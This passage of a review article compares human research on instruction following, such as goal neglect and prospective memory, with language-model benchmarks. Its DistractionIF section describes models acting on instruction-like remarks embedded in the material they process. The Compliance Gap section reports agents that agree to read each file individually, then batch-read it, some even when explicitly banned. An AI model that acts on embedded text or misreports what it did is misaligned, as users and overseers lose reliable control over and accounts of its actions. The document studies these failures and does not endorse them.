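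In that experiment, people were already about to press a key. In *Reflexive activation of newly instructed stimulus–response rules*, Meiran, Pereg and colleagues told participants not to respond at all until the rules applied. The letters still activated the side of the motor cortex that controlled the instructed hand. A new rule can therefore trigger preparation for a movement even when the person does not intend to move.

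Longman and colleagues used the NEXT design to test how specific a rule must be to have this effect. Some participants read only a label, such as "apple", but drawings they had not seen in the instructions still produced the effect. In a further experiment with broader categories, such as "fruit", the size of the effect did not depend on how abstract people rated the category. The effect was much smaller, however, when the rule called for a response that was related in meaning to the fixed key press but which people had to carry out differently.

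This last finding fits poorly with the first experiment by Liefooghe and colleagues, in which changing fingers did not weaken the effect. But that experiment compared separate groups of 17 or 18 people, so it could have missed a moderate reduction. An abstract idea of "left" may be enough to cause some interference, and the interference may be stronger when the two responses are physically the same.

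### Whether people must intend to act

The participants who withheld their responses did not intend to press a key at that moment, but did intend to apply the rules a few seconds later. Researchers disagree about whether the automatic effects of instructions require this later intention. The second experiment by Liefooghe and colleagues suggests that they do. But in 2018 two of those researchers, Liefooghe and De Houwer, argued that the effects do not require it, and Longman and colleagues cite their paper as an exception to the prevailing view.

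A more recent study, *Instructing somebody else to act* (Van der Biest, Pedinoff and colleagues, 2024), tested 48 pairs of participants. In each pair, an instructor heard two rules through headphones and repeated them aloud to a partner. The instructor then did the font task with the same words while the partner waited to use the rules. Half of the partners had to carry out the rules, and the other half only had to judge whether a word and a response belonged together. The instructors never had to apply the rules themselves.

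The instructors still showed a small effect, responding in 565 milliseconds with 4% errors on congruent trials and in 570 milliseconds with 5% errors on incongruent ones. The partner's task made no detectable difference. In a later experiment, people repeated the rules aloud without a partner, and Van der Biest and colleagues concluded that the effect is not exclusively social.

A 5-millisecond effect would have been easy to miss in the earlier study. For the three groups who only had to remember the rules, taken together, the published variance implies a standard error of about 6 milliseconds for the difference between congruent and incongruent trials. The average difference in these groups was about 9 milliseconds in the opposite direction. That is good evidence against an effect as large as the 23 milliseconds in the group that had to act, but it cannot rule out an effect of a few milliseconds.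 Van der Biest and colleagues could better detect a small effect because each instructor completed about 485 font trials, compared with at most 144 per person, excluding practice, in the study by Liefooghe and colleagues.

So an intention to act probably makes the effect larger but isn't strictly necessary. The instructors are an imperfect test of this because they shared a score with their partner and could win a prize together, which may have led them to prepare the action on the partner's behalf. Saying "cat, left" aloud may also strengthen the link in a way that silent reading does not. The experiment without a partner makes the first explanation less likely but does not rule out the second.

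### A prepared task set or a memory of the instruction

The dispute about intention is connected to a dispute about what causes the effect. Liefooghe and colleagues attribute the effect to a task set. In their account, a person who expects to act on "if N, press left" holds the rule in procedural form, so an N triggers the response even during another task. Automatic effects of instructions tend to disappear when people have to hold more in mind, as expected if the rule needs space in a limited store.

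Practised tasks interfere differently. When people switch between two familiar tasks, neither an extra memory load nor preparing one task further in advance changes the congruency effect. Liefooghe and colleagues concluded that interference from practised pairings comes from long-term memory, while interference from instructed ones comes from a task set that the person is keeping ready.

Five years later, Liefooghe and De Houwer proposed a different explanation in the review of automatic effects they wrote with Meiran. When a person reads "if X, press left", they may store a memory of that event. Seeing X later brings back the memory, including "left", which biases them towards that key. On this view, paying attention to the instruction could be enough to produce the effect, without any preparation to follow it. The review cites an experiment in which people only watched pairings of stimuli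 and responses, without having to carry them out, and a form of the effect still appeared.

The memory account explains why the instructors in the experiment by Van der Biest and colleagues were affected by rules that they would never use. It is harder to reconcile with the results from the group that studied the rules for eight seconds in order to recite them. These people must have remembered the rules well, yet the rules had no detectable effect on their responses. A defender of the account could reply that intending to act changes what people store, for instance by making them imagine the key press. However, that addition makes the account similar to the idea of a prepared task set.

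Another experiment in the review can be explained by either memory retrieval or advance preparation. People learned what their actions would produce, for example that pressing the left key would make a Q appear on the screen. When they later responded to the font of a Q, they were faster if the correct key was the left one. The letter influenced the action, even though the instruction described the action producing the letter. Memory retrieval can explain this because a memory that ties the two together would work in both directions. Preparation can also explain it, because at the end of each run people had to fill in a missing letter by pressing the correct key for it, which gave them a reason to prepare the link from letter to key as well.

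The fading of the NEXT effect is more informative. The instruction was equally recent whether two or ten green trials were to follow, so a simple memory trace should have been about equally strong in both cases. The difference in the effect suggests that keeping the rule ready does more than remembering it. A reasonable reading of all these results is that a stored memory can produce a small effect, and active preparation strengthens and sustains that effect.

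### Why the two designs disagree

The inducer-diagnostic and NEXT designs are supposed to measure the same thing, but their effects differ in size. Meiran and colleagues suggested that this is partly because studies with the inducer-diagnostic design averaged over all the diagnostic trials, up to 16 in a run. The NEXT effect is largest on the first trial and can fade after it. If the inducer-diagnostic effect fades in the same way, averaging would underestimate its initial size.

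In *Automatic effects of instructions*, Amir, Peleg and Meiran (2022) tested several explanations for the gap between the designs. They first analysed a large existing data set from each design and found that differences in data analysis explained part of the gap. But the size of the effect on the first step after the instructions still differed between the designs, so pooling cannot be the whole explanation. In the inducer-diagnostic data, from 165 students, the effect was also stable across the diagnostic trials, with no sign of an early peak.

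Amir and colleagues then made the NEXT design more like the other one. They varied whether the instructions were concrete or abstract, and how complex a choice people had to make before the rules applied. Neither change affected the size of the effect in the expected direction, so much of the difference remains unexplained.

The designs also give different results about which people are most affected. With the NEXT design, Meiran and another team found smaller effects in young adults who had greater mental speed and in those who were better prepared for the green trials. This is surprising if the effect measures preparation, because the best-prepared people should then have the most interference. Children aged 4 to 11 also showed larger effects than 17- to 19-year-olds. Meiran and colleagues suggest that more able people represent the task as a hierarchy, in which they first use the colour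 to decide whether the letter rules apply. This would let them keep the rules ready without applying them too soon.

The inducer-diagnostic data showed the opposite relation. Students with larger congruency effects responded faster when the green word finally appeared, with a correlation of about −0.25 between the size of the effect and response time. Individual students also tended to respond faster in runs where their own effect was larger, but this tendency was very weak. These results support the original idea that a rule interferes more when it is more ready for use.

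The conflict may arise because people see the red and green phases of NEXT as parts of a single task. Someone good at the whole task will respond quickly to green letters and ignore red ones. The font and letter tasks are more clearly separate, so performance on one may reveal more about how strongly a person is holding the other in mind. Individual scores are also noisy. In the inducer-diagnostic data, the effect in one half of the trials poorly predicted the effect in the other half, with an estimated reliability of only 0.33. It is therefore safest to apply the finding that abler adults show smaller effects only to the NEXT design.

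### Instructions that a language model should ignore

Language models also let instructions influence tasks they do not belong to. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, measured this with a benchmark called DistractionIF. A model receives a text and one main instruction, such as to translate the text or extract the names from it. The text contains three remarks that resemble instructions but are leftovers from ordinary work, such as an editor's note to revise a paragraph or a stray "Output as JSON". The model should treat these remarks as part of the material rather than act on them.

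Su and colleagues drew the remarks from a library of more than 40 types and had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, work them into realistic emails, drafts and notes. They presented the same kind of material in three ways: with the instruction and the text in a single message, with the text first and the instruction in a later message, and with the main instruction in the system prompt, where a developer sets out how the model should behave. A response passed only if it carried out the main task, kept the right format and resisted all three remarks. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the researchers checked 200 of its judgements for each of a selection of models.

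In the Qwen3 family, larger models did worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, passed 66% of the time when it answered without reasoning first. The largest, with 235 billion, passed only 38%. Reasoning before answering lowered the pass rate of models with up to about 32 billion parameters that use all of them for every token. It raised the pass rate of three models that use only some of their parameters for each token, including the largest. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of this architecture from that of size. The 2025 proprietary models they tested generally did better, but none resisted the remarks completely.

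To see what changes as models grow, the researchers took 131 responses in which the largest model had gone badly wrong. They measured how likely smaller models found these responses, compared with correct ones. Their measure was perplexity, which is low when a model expects a text and high when the text surprises it:

robustness ratio = perplexity of the distracted response / perplexity of the correct response

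The ratio fell from 2.24 in the smallest model to 1.30 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Its logarithm, which is roughly a log-probability margin per token, fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. All the models measured assigned higher probability to the correct responses on average, but the margin was much smaller in the larger models.

Su and colleagues interpret this as a loss of the ability to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart. But the distracted responses came from a Qwen3 model and the correct ones from Gemini 3 Pro, so larger Qwen3 models may assign higher probability to the distracted responses partly because the phrasing is similar to their own. Further training also suggests that the ratio only partly explains how well a model resists the remarks. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward an 8-billion-parameter model for resisting them, its pass rate on single messages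 rose from 54% to 66%, but its ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51.

In both DistractionIF and the human experiments, an instruction affects the wrong task, but only the human participants have been told to follow it. In the inducer-diagnostic design, the person will soon have to apply the letter rules, so it makes sense to prepare those rules in advance. The interference is a side effect of that preparation, and it happens even though the person knows the rules apply only to green letters. A model that follows one of the remarks in DistractionIF has made a mistake about which parts of its prompt are instructions.

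The failures also differ. People nearly always press the correct key in the font task and are only a little slower, whereas a distracted model carries out the wrong instruction, for instance by producing a table when the user asked for a translation. The poor results of larger models and the smaller effects in abler adults therefore do not show that ability works in opposite ways in the two cases. DistractionIF is at most a loose behavioural counterpart to the human findings, since it does not test whether a legitimate rule interferes before it is needed.

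### A direct test for language models

A direct test would give a model a rule that it will really need and measure the rule's influence on another task before then. Standard text models do not see fonts, so brackets can take the place of upright and italic letters. A prompt might read:

> Here are two rules for later. When a word has a star before it, answer "left" if the word is dax and "right" if the word is wug. Until you see a star, ignore which word it is. Answer "left" if it is in round brackets and "right" if it is in square brackets. Reply with one word. The first item is: [dax]

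The correct answer is "right", because of the square brackets. The waiting rule links dax to "left", so the item is incongruent. Dax in round brackets would be congruent. For wug, square brackets are congruent and round ones incongruent. Using all four items cancels out any general preference for answering "left" or "right". The researchers would also need to swap dax and wug in half of the prompts, in case the model already associates dax with one of the answers. They would also need to repeat the test with many other invented words.

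For each item, they would compute a margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. The interference is the average margin on congruent items minus the average margin on incongruent items. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 and the wrong one 0.04 on congruent items, a margin of about 3.2. On incongruent items, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.10, a margin of about 2.2. The interference is 1.0, even though the correct answer is the more probable one every time. The model would have to answer without reasoning first, since written reasoning would add text about the rules between the item and the answer.

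The researchers should begin with one item per prompt, because earlier answers would serve as worked examples of the bracket task and could hide the interference. They could then add 4, 8 or 16 answered items to see whether the interference fades. They should also give the model starred items in separate prompts to check that it can apply the waiting rule. Otherwise, a lack of interference might only mean that the model had failed to take up the rule.

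The most important controls test why any interference occurs. A prompt that contains "left" and "dax" close together might make "left" more likely after dax because the model links words that have appeared together, even if it has not prepared a rule. Three further versions of the prompt could help separate these explanations. In the first, the model has to repeat the two rules word for word when it sees a star, but never apply them. In the second, an extra sentence cancels the rules before the first item. In the third, the text contains no rule and only mentions that dax was printed on the left of a page and wug on the right.

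The table gives two possible patterns of interference. All the numbers are invented.

| Version of the prompt | If interference depends on having to use the rule | If it depends on words appearing together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules to be carried out | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rules to be recalled only | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rules cancelled | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Words paired without a rule | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The first pattern would make the effect a counterpart in conditions, because the effect would shrink under the same change of instructions that removed it in the second experiment by Liefooghe and colleagues. The second pattern would be closer to the memory account, in which a record of the pairing is enough to produce the effect, but it would also be compatible with simple word association. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could keep "dax" and "left" together in the prompt but change the rule, for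 example by stating that dax never calls for "left". If the interference stayed the same, the model would be responding to the words and not to the rule.

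## Understanding an instruction without carrying it out

Although a rule can interfere with behaviour before it is needed, it can also have no effect when it applies, even in people who can state it exactly. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described patients with major frontal lobe damage who could repeat a rule but did not follow it. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, call this a characteristic failure of such patients.

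Young children without brain damage can also understand an instruction and fail to carry it out. In 1996, Zelazo, Frye and Rapus had three-year-olds do a simple sorting task by one rule and then told them to switch to another. The children kept using the first rule, although they could accurately state the new one when asked. Verbruggen, McLaren and colleagues, in *Structure and implementation of novel task rules*, take this to mean that the children had trouble implementing the rule, not remembering it. Bhandari and Duncan (2014), in *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour*, point out that children who have to sort cards first by one feature and then by another do better if the two features are physically separate. Part of the difficulty may therefore be keeping the two rules apart.

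### Goal neglect in healthy adults

In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) called disregarding a requirement that one has understood "goal neglect". *Binet's Error* describes the task they used to measure it. Pairs of letters and digits appear in quick succession, and the person has to report only the letters on one side until a cue signals a switch to the other. Someone who neglects the cue keeps reporting from the same side. The experimenters check carefully that people understand and remember the instructions, but people still often fail to follow them. The task was originally meant for patients with frontal-lobe damage, but *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* notes that the same failure was found in the general population.

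Duncan and his co-workers proposed that general intelligence largely reflects the control functions of the frontal lobe. One objection is that damage to this region often leaves a patient's IQ unchanged. Duncan replied that IQ tests measure both acquired knowledge and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and that the frontal lobes matter for fluid intelligence.

The 2012 study shows how common goal neglect can be. Duncan and colleagues selected 88 adults aged 19 to 65 with a wide range of intelligence scores. Each person learned two tasks, one with five rules for responding to displays of animals and the other with five rules for displays of shapes. They had 30 seconds to read each rule, then explained how they would respond in each situation. The experimenters corrected mistakes and repeated the questions until every answer was right. After some practice, people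 did 40 trials of each task, with just over two seconds for each response.

On average, people got 56% of their responses right. They neglected 28% of the rules, meaning that they responded correctly on fewer than a quarter of the trials that called for the rule. In 65% of those cases, they still stated the rule correctly at the end. People therefore remembered but hardly ever followed about 18% of all the rules. Some of these failures may reflect slowness, because people had to respond before the next display appeared.

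People with higher fluid intelligence followed the rules better, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation stayed the same when the researchers left out every rule that a person had described wrongly at the end, so forgetting the rules does not explain it. Scores on conventional memory tests, such as repeating a list of digits, correlated less strongly with fluid intelligence, at 0.35 to 0.45. Duncan and his co-workers think that following new rules and solving unfamiliar problems both require people to build a mental programme that brings up the right rule at each step.

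### What makes people neglect a rule

People neglect a rule more often when the instructions also contain rules that they will not need. Bhandari and Duncan describe a 2008 experiment in which Duncan and another team showed people pairs of digits surrounded by coloured shapes. People had to press a key on the side of the larger digit if the two shapes matched in colour or form but not both, and otherwise do nothing. One group learned only these rules. The other group also learned and practised adding the digits whenever no shapes appeared. The experimenters then told this second group that every trial in the main experiment would have shapes.

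Both groups did the same task, but the group with the extra instruction was much more likely to neglect a rule. A common error was to press a key when the shapes matched in both features. People never had to act on the extra rule during the task, so this failure differs from those caused by doing a second task at the same time. Duncan's team suggested that people build a task model with limited capacity, and that rules compete for space in it as people take in the instructions.

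Bhandari and Duncan found that extra rules made people more likely to neglect a rule in the same part of a task, but not in the other part, so the total number of rules is not what matters. They gave 32 people tasks with two parts, such as one about vehicles and one about books. In each part, people usually had to touch a box containing a lower-case letter, but on a quarter of trials, a dot under that box meant that they should touch the dot instead. In some conditions, a part also had extra rules for choosing which of four pictures to respond to. In the 2008 experiment, both sets of rules were about pairs of digits, which may have made them hard to keep separate.

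Neglect also developed over the first few trials and then stabilized. If people lost a rule while reading the instructions, they should neglect it from the start. Bhandari and Duncan suggest instead that people have to retrieve the relevant rule at each decision, and that closely related rules make it harder to pick out. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* fits this explanation. People had to apply only one rule at a time, but they missed more targets when it came from a set of four than from a set of two. Activity in frontal and parietal regions was also weaker with four rules.

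### Preparing to act and memorising

Brain imaging offers some support for a separate step between knowing a rule and acting on it. In *There is more into 'doing' than 'knowing'*, Demanet, Liefooghe and colleagues (2016) concluded that the right inferior frontal sulcus, a groove on the side of the frontal lobe, has a function specific to implementing verbal instructions rather than memorising them. Duncan and his co-workers associate the inferior frontal sulcus, among other regions, with fluid reasoning. Activity in these regions increases as people receive new instructions, and damage to them selectively impairs fluid reasoning.

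"Specific" may be too strong, since Sobrado and colleagues found that preparing to act and preparing to compare sentences involved overlapping regions. The contrast also doesn't quite match goal neglect, in which people are told to act on a rule and don't. People who only memorise a rule have been told that they need not act on it, like those in the earlier experiment who had to recite their rules and showed no interference from them. The imaging results suggest where the failure to act might occur, but not why.

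Acting on instructions is sometimes easier than stating them. *Following instructions in a dual-task paradigm* describes an "action advantage", in which people recall a series of instructions better by performing them than by repeating them aloud. When people perform a series in order, each step follows the last. In the goal-neglect tasks, they have to recognise when each rule applies, which may be why they can recite a rule but not follow it.

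### Promises and tool logs

Language models can also agree to an instruction and then not follow it. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, measured this in AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools. An agent had to check 50 files. It could open them one at a time or use a tool that processed many at once. Shin compared what the agent wrote with a log of the tools it used:

compliance gap = share of sessions in which the model says it will follow the procedure − share in which the log shows that it did

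In the default condition, the six models said in at least 90% of the 60 sessions that they would follow the procedure, but none of them ever opened a file individually. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions and complied in none.

The wording of the instruction matters a great deal here. Shin gives the default wording as "check these files", which specifies no procedure, but the task description is "read each file individually". The models agreed to that procedure, so the prompt probably included some version of it too. But the prompt did not explicitly forbid the batch tool. The table shows the percentage of files each model opened individually under three other wordings.

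| Model | "do NOT batch read" | "deadline tomorrow" | "as a senior auditor" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 70 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 48 | 62 |

With an explicit ban, four of the six models opened at least 90% of the files individually. GPT-4o and Llama were the clearest cases of disobedience, mostly or entirely ignoring the ban. The effect of the deadline is odd, because a short deadline is a reason to use the faster tool. Either the models were very sensitive to small changes in wording, or the prompts differed in more than the quoted phrase.

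The models could follow the procedure, since they did so after a single correction in all 30 sessions that had begun with the default wording. When Shin also removed the batch tools for three of the models, two opened every file individually, while Llama opened only 24% of them. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

### Acknowledged omissions

A model's answer sometimes mentions the condition it fails to meet. In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) tested models on requests with several conditions, such as one for three Spanish explorers who had sailed around the world. GPT-4o's answer included Ferdinand Magellan, with a note that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. Hao and colleagues found that models' answers often included a note that they might not fully satisfy the request, typically when the wrong answer was someone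 famous. They suspect instruction tuning is responsible, because it encourages models to explain their reasoning. They did not measure how often this happens, and they tested no models that reason before answering.

A model writes its answer from beginning to end, so a caveat after Magellan's name may only be a comment on a choice it has already made. A caveat before the name is better evidence that the model was using the condition when it chose. Even then, the model may be offering the closest answer it has, and a person who openly does that has not neglected the condition. Similarly, when Hao and colleagues asked models to compare three articles but supplied only two, some models invented the missing article, said it was hypothetical, and carried on.

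### Understanding a scene and acting in it

Researchers can use robots to test separately whether a model understands what it sees and whether it does the right thing. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that control a simulated robot from camera images and written instructions. Each scene allowed several tasks, so the image alone did not reveal which one the user wanted. The researchers gave each model an intent score for going after the right object or following the right route, and an execution score for completing the movement.

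The models did much worse when the scene or the instruction differed from their training. In a test of spatial relations such as "to the left of", π0.5's intent score fell from 99% to 46% when the objects swapped places. Across all the tests, its average intent score was 56% and its execution score 53%, so most of its failures came from choosing the wrong action rather than from clumsy movement. Its average intent score was only 12% when it received no instruction, so it did make some use of language.

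Guo and colleagues tested understanding directly by asking 20 questions about the objects in one scene, their colours and their positions. The part of π0.5 that processes images and language answered only three correctly, even after training on the robot tasks. When it answered correctly, the robot still did the wrong thing about half the time, though this figure is rough because there were so few correct answers.

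A stronger vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered 19 of the 20 questions correctly. The researchers connected it to a component that generates movements and trained the combined system on 16 tasks. The system's intent score was 68% in familiar arrangements but 6% when objects were swapped. Further training on questions about images, meant to preserve the model's understanding, did not help.

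This shows that a model can understand a scene well even when the robot acts incorrectly in it. It is weaker evidence that a model can know an instruction without following it, because the questions were about the scene, not the instruction. A person with goal neglect can state the rule they fail to follow. Guo and colleagues think that the robot models treat instructions as shallow labels for tasks. If so, the models may never have understood the rule.

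### What a correct restatement shows

Participants in the 2012 study explained the rules without the instructions in front of them. They also had to say how they would respond in particular situations, which requires more than repeating a sentence. A language model still has the instruction in its prompt and can produce "Yes, I will read each file individually" by copying most of the words. Its agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of understanding than a person's correct recall. The agreement is also a prediction about what the model will do next, which may be wrong even if the model has interpreted the instruction correctly.

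A better test would ask the model to apply the instruction to an example. In a separate copy of the conversation, researchers could describe a single command that summarises all 50 files and ask whether using it counts as reading each file individually. If the model reliably said no but used such a command itself, that would be much closer to goal neglect. This is plausible because Li and colleagues found that a model's internal activity can identify a task without being able to make the model perform it.

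### Reward or preparation?

Shin attributes the compliance gap to training rather than to a failure to prepare the rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If they see only the text, they will reward a promise to read every file whether or not the model keeps it. Shin argues that this makes a gap inevitable on average. The proof rests on three stated assumptions:

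- The user benefits only from what the model does.
- The reward depends only on what the model writes.
- The same text can accompany different actions.

It follows that a model that keeps its promise and one that doesn't can earn the same reward, even though the first serves the user better. But this does not show which of them will result from training. To reach the conclusion, the proof also has to assume that training rewards promises and that models tend to take the easiest course of action when the reward is the same. These assumptions are plausible, but they do not follow from the others.

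As Shin acknowledges, the assumption about reward also fails if training takes account of what the model did. But rewarding a correct final result would not necessarily solve the problem, because a model could still get that reward without following the procedure.

The best evidence for Shin's explanation is that compliance varied between tasks. Models followed the procedure 97% of the time when they had to record a reason for each decision, which produces text that people can see and may like. They followed it 4% of the time when they had to find and mask personal information before analysing a document. That task had no batch tool, so the models were not simply choosing a faster tool. Average compliance was 63% when they had to report on each file before opening the next, and 0% when they only had to read the files.

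A failure of preparation would not obviously produce this pattern, but the tasks differ in more than reward. Writing down reasons may be easier for a language model than carrying out steps in the right order. Shin did not measure how much reward each behaviour earned, or compare the same model before and after training on human preferences. In a small pilot, Shin trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on examples of compliance. They chose the right tool more often but never completed the whole procedure. Shin attributes this to the earlier reward training, but the models may also have been too small to complete such a long sequence.

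Corrections and explicit bans could work either by making a poorly prepared rule more active or by making it clearer what the user wants, so their success does not show which explanation is right. Following the 2008 experiment, researchers could run a more informative comparison by adding rules for a type of file that the prompt makes clear will not appear. If these rules made the model less likely to follow the original procedure, its failure would resemble goal neglect both in behaviour and in the conditions that produce it. If compliance depended only on whether a shortcut was available and whether training had rewarded the procedure, Shin's explanation would be stronger.

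For now, reward explains the compliance gap somewhat better than poor preparation does, and the models resemble people showing goal neglect only in their behaviour. People in the goal-neglect experiments had little to gain by ignoring a rule, whereas the batch tool saved the models 50 separate steps. A closer human comparison may be people who say they followed a procedure but skip parts of it. Shin cites a gap of 96.5 percentage points in audits of surgical safety checklists, nearly as large as Claude Sonnet 4's.

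## Too many instructions, delayed instructions and busy tasks

People neglect a rule more often when they have to pick it out from several related ones, even if they can state them all. People can hold only a few things in mind at once. As Kutomanov recounts in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), George Miller put the span of short-term memory at about seven meaningful units, and Nelson Cowan later put its central capacity at about four. A new instruction shares this limited capacity with other instructions and with whatever else the person is doing.

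### One limit with two effects

If new rules take up limited space in working memory, filling that space with other material should make people worse at using the rules, and should also make the rules less likely to interfere before they are needed. Cohen-Kdoshay and Meiran found the second effect in *The representation of instructions in working memory leads to autonomous response activation* (2007). Their participants responded to a symbol in the middle of the screen and tried to ignore the symbols beside it. When new symbols came with new rules, the neighbouring symbols interfered from the first few trials, too early for practice to explain it. The interference disappeared when participants had to hold other material in working memory.

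The two effects go together because the same readiness helps when a rule applies and interferes when it doesn't. Suppose a person has "if N, press left" ready. Seeing an N then starts to trigger a left key press, whether the letter is green and the rule applies or black and the rule doesn't. If the person also has to remember a list of digits, they may still be able to recite the rule, but the N has little effect in either case. So when a person under load suffers less interference from a waiting rule, they may be less prepared to use it rather than better at controlling it.

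Prospective memory, remembering to carry out an intention at the right moment, is also sensitive to load. In a typical experiment, people sort words into categories and have to press a special key, without being prompted, if a particular word appears. They fail to press it more often when the sorting task is demanding. Holding the intention also worsens performance on the main task, as Smith found in a 2003 study that Mittal cites in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026).

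How much a delayed instruction slows the current task depends on the cue. In 2005, Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues compared people watching for a whole word, such as "tortoise", with people watching for a syllable, such as "tor". The sorting task already required people to read each word, so noticing "tortoise" took little extra effort. Noticing "tor" required a separate check, which slowed the sorting.

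People can reduce the effort by deciding in advance what will prompt the action. In *Implementation Intentions* (1999), Gollwitzer recommended plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". In one study he described, students agreed to write a report about their Christmas Eve within two days. About three quarters of those who had chosen a time and place wrote it, compared with a third of the others. In 2006, Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations. The plan turns a general goal into something like a stimulus-response rule, so the situation can prompt the action. This might also make the action harder to hold back if the cue appears at the wrong time.

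### A formatting rule and a second task

Mittal tested whether language models also drop an instruction when they have something else to do. The experiments used 90 writing requests, each with a formatting rule that a program could check, such as writing an essay in capital letters. Mittal then added a second task to the prompt, such as a trivia question, a set of arithmetic problems or a news article to summarise. Three models answered more than 8,000 prompts in total: OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, both from 2025, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, from December 2024. The effect of the second task is a difference between two compliance rates:

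drop = compliance without a second task − compliance with a second task

The table shows DeepSeek's compliance rates, in percent. The last column shows the rates when the prompt had the rule under a heading in capitals and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions.

| Second task | Rule inside the writing request | Rule highlighted, with reminder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.3 | – |
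| Trivia question | 83.0 | 92.2 |
| Multiple-choice question | 77.4 | 92.2 |
| One arithmetic problem | 78.5 | 91.5 |
| Three arithmetic problems | 84.4 | 100.0 |
| Five arithmetic problems | 72.2 | 100.0 |
| Article to summarise | 78.9 | 100.0 |

With five arithmetic problems, for example, DeepSeek's compliance fell from 89.3% to 72.2%, though the second figure is a rough estimate (95% confidence interval 59% to 83%). With the highlighted rule and the reminder, compliance was 100%. DeepSeek also did better with three problems than with one, so more work does not always lower compliance further. Mittal summarises the drops across all models as 2 to 21%, but in the main results they range from 1.1 points, for Llama with a trivia question, to 19.5 points, for o4-mini with five problems.

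The highlighted prompts brought all three models to between 90% and 100%, but they also left out the original writing request, so the models had one task instead of two. This may explain much of the recovery. A smaller experiment isolated the reminder's effect by adding it to prompts that were otherwise built the same way, with one to five formatting rules each. The share of answers that followed every rule rose by only 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek, and it fell in some conditions.

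Compliance fell most for rules about the end of an answer. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and by 17 for the other two models. Compliance with bans on certain words or on commas hardly fell. There were only six rules of each type, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the contrast appeared in all three models. Mittal compares it with prospective memory, because a ban applies at every word, while a closing phrase is only due at the end of the answer.

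The failures also suggest that models may apply a rule to only part of the answer rather than forget it. Mittal read all 187 answers in which a model completed the second task but broke a rule that it had followed without that task. Mittal assigned 169 of them to categories in which the model followed the rule in one part of the answer but not throughout. In one case, o4-mini had to finish a rap song with "Peace!" and add no words after it. It finished the song with "Peace!" and then summarised a news article, as the prompt also requested. A person who forgets an intention usually does nothing when the moment comes, but o4-mini did perform the action at the end of the song. The prompt did not make clear that the rule covered the whole answer.

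The formatting rules also made the second task harder, much as keeping an intention in mind slows people down. o4-mini's accuracy on single arithmetic problems fell from 93% to 86% when it also had to follow a formatting rule. Mittal highlights a much larger fall, from 93% to 27%, but that comparison both adds a formatting rule and increases the number of problems from one to three.

### Waiting for a moment that nobody announces

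In those experiments, the model could start following the rule as soon as it began to answer. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer delays. In one of its conversations, a user mentions that a cello is in the trunk of a taxi. After some unrelated exchanges, the user writes, "I've arrived." The model should now mention the cello without being asked.

The benchmark has 1,265 tasks of this kind in three versions. In the first, the user's last message contains only the trigger. In the second, it also contains an unrelated request. In the third, the user has already dealt with the problem, so the model should not give a reminder. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

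| Model | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, plus another request | No reminder needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 63 | 22 | 83 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 73 | 37 | 77 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version (2025) | 93 | 64 | 63 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning (2025) | 90 | 65 | 43 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning (2025) | 98 | 92 | 44 |

When it reasoned at length, GPT-5.2 rarely missed a moment that called for a reminder, but it also gave one in 56% of the cases that needed none. The first two columns are not enough to judge a model by, because a model that gave a reminder every time would score 100% in both and 0% in the third. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models with strong reasoning may come to rely on giving reminders too often. GPT-5.2's results only partly support this, since reasoning helped it catch more of the right moments without changing the number of false alarms.

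In these conversations the user never gives an instruction, so a missed reminder may mean that the model failed to identify a risk rather than that it failed to carry out an intention. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a version in which the user also asks for a warning if they forget. On tasks like the one about the cello, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 57% to 100%. The score then fell to 60% when the last message contained another request, to 81% when the conversation was 40,000 tokens long, and to 41% when both were true. This version is closer to human prospective memory than Mittal's experiments are, because the model has an explicit instruction to carry out later and misses it more often when the last message also contains another request. It is reasonable to call this a counterpart in conditions.

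The models still had the information. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of direct questions about the earlier detail correctly, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens, while its score for unprompted reminders fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to below 40%. The score stayed at about 90% on one type of task, in which the user stated a personal rule and later proposed to break it. In that task, the two messages usually shared words. Shared words make the earlier message easier to find, a little like the whole word "tortoise" in the human experiment.

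Zhang and colleagues also gave models one of 30 competition mathematics problems to solve before the trigger appeared, and left their full reasoning in the conversation. Qwen3-235B gave the right reminder about 76% of the time after some 3,000 tokens of reasoning, but only about 40% of the time after 50,000. When the reasoning ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tokens, it gave the right reminder 47% of the time if it had solved the problem and 38% if it had failed.

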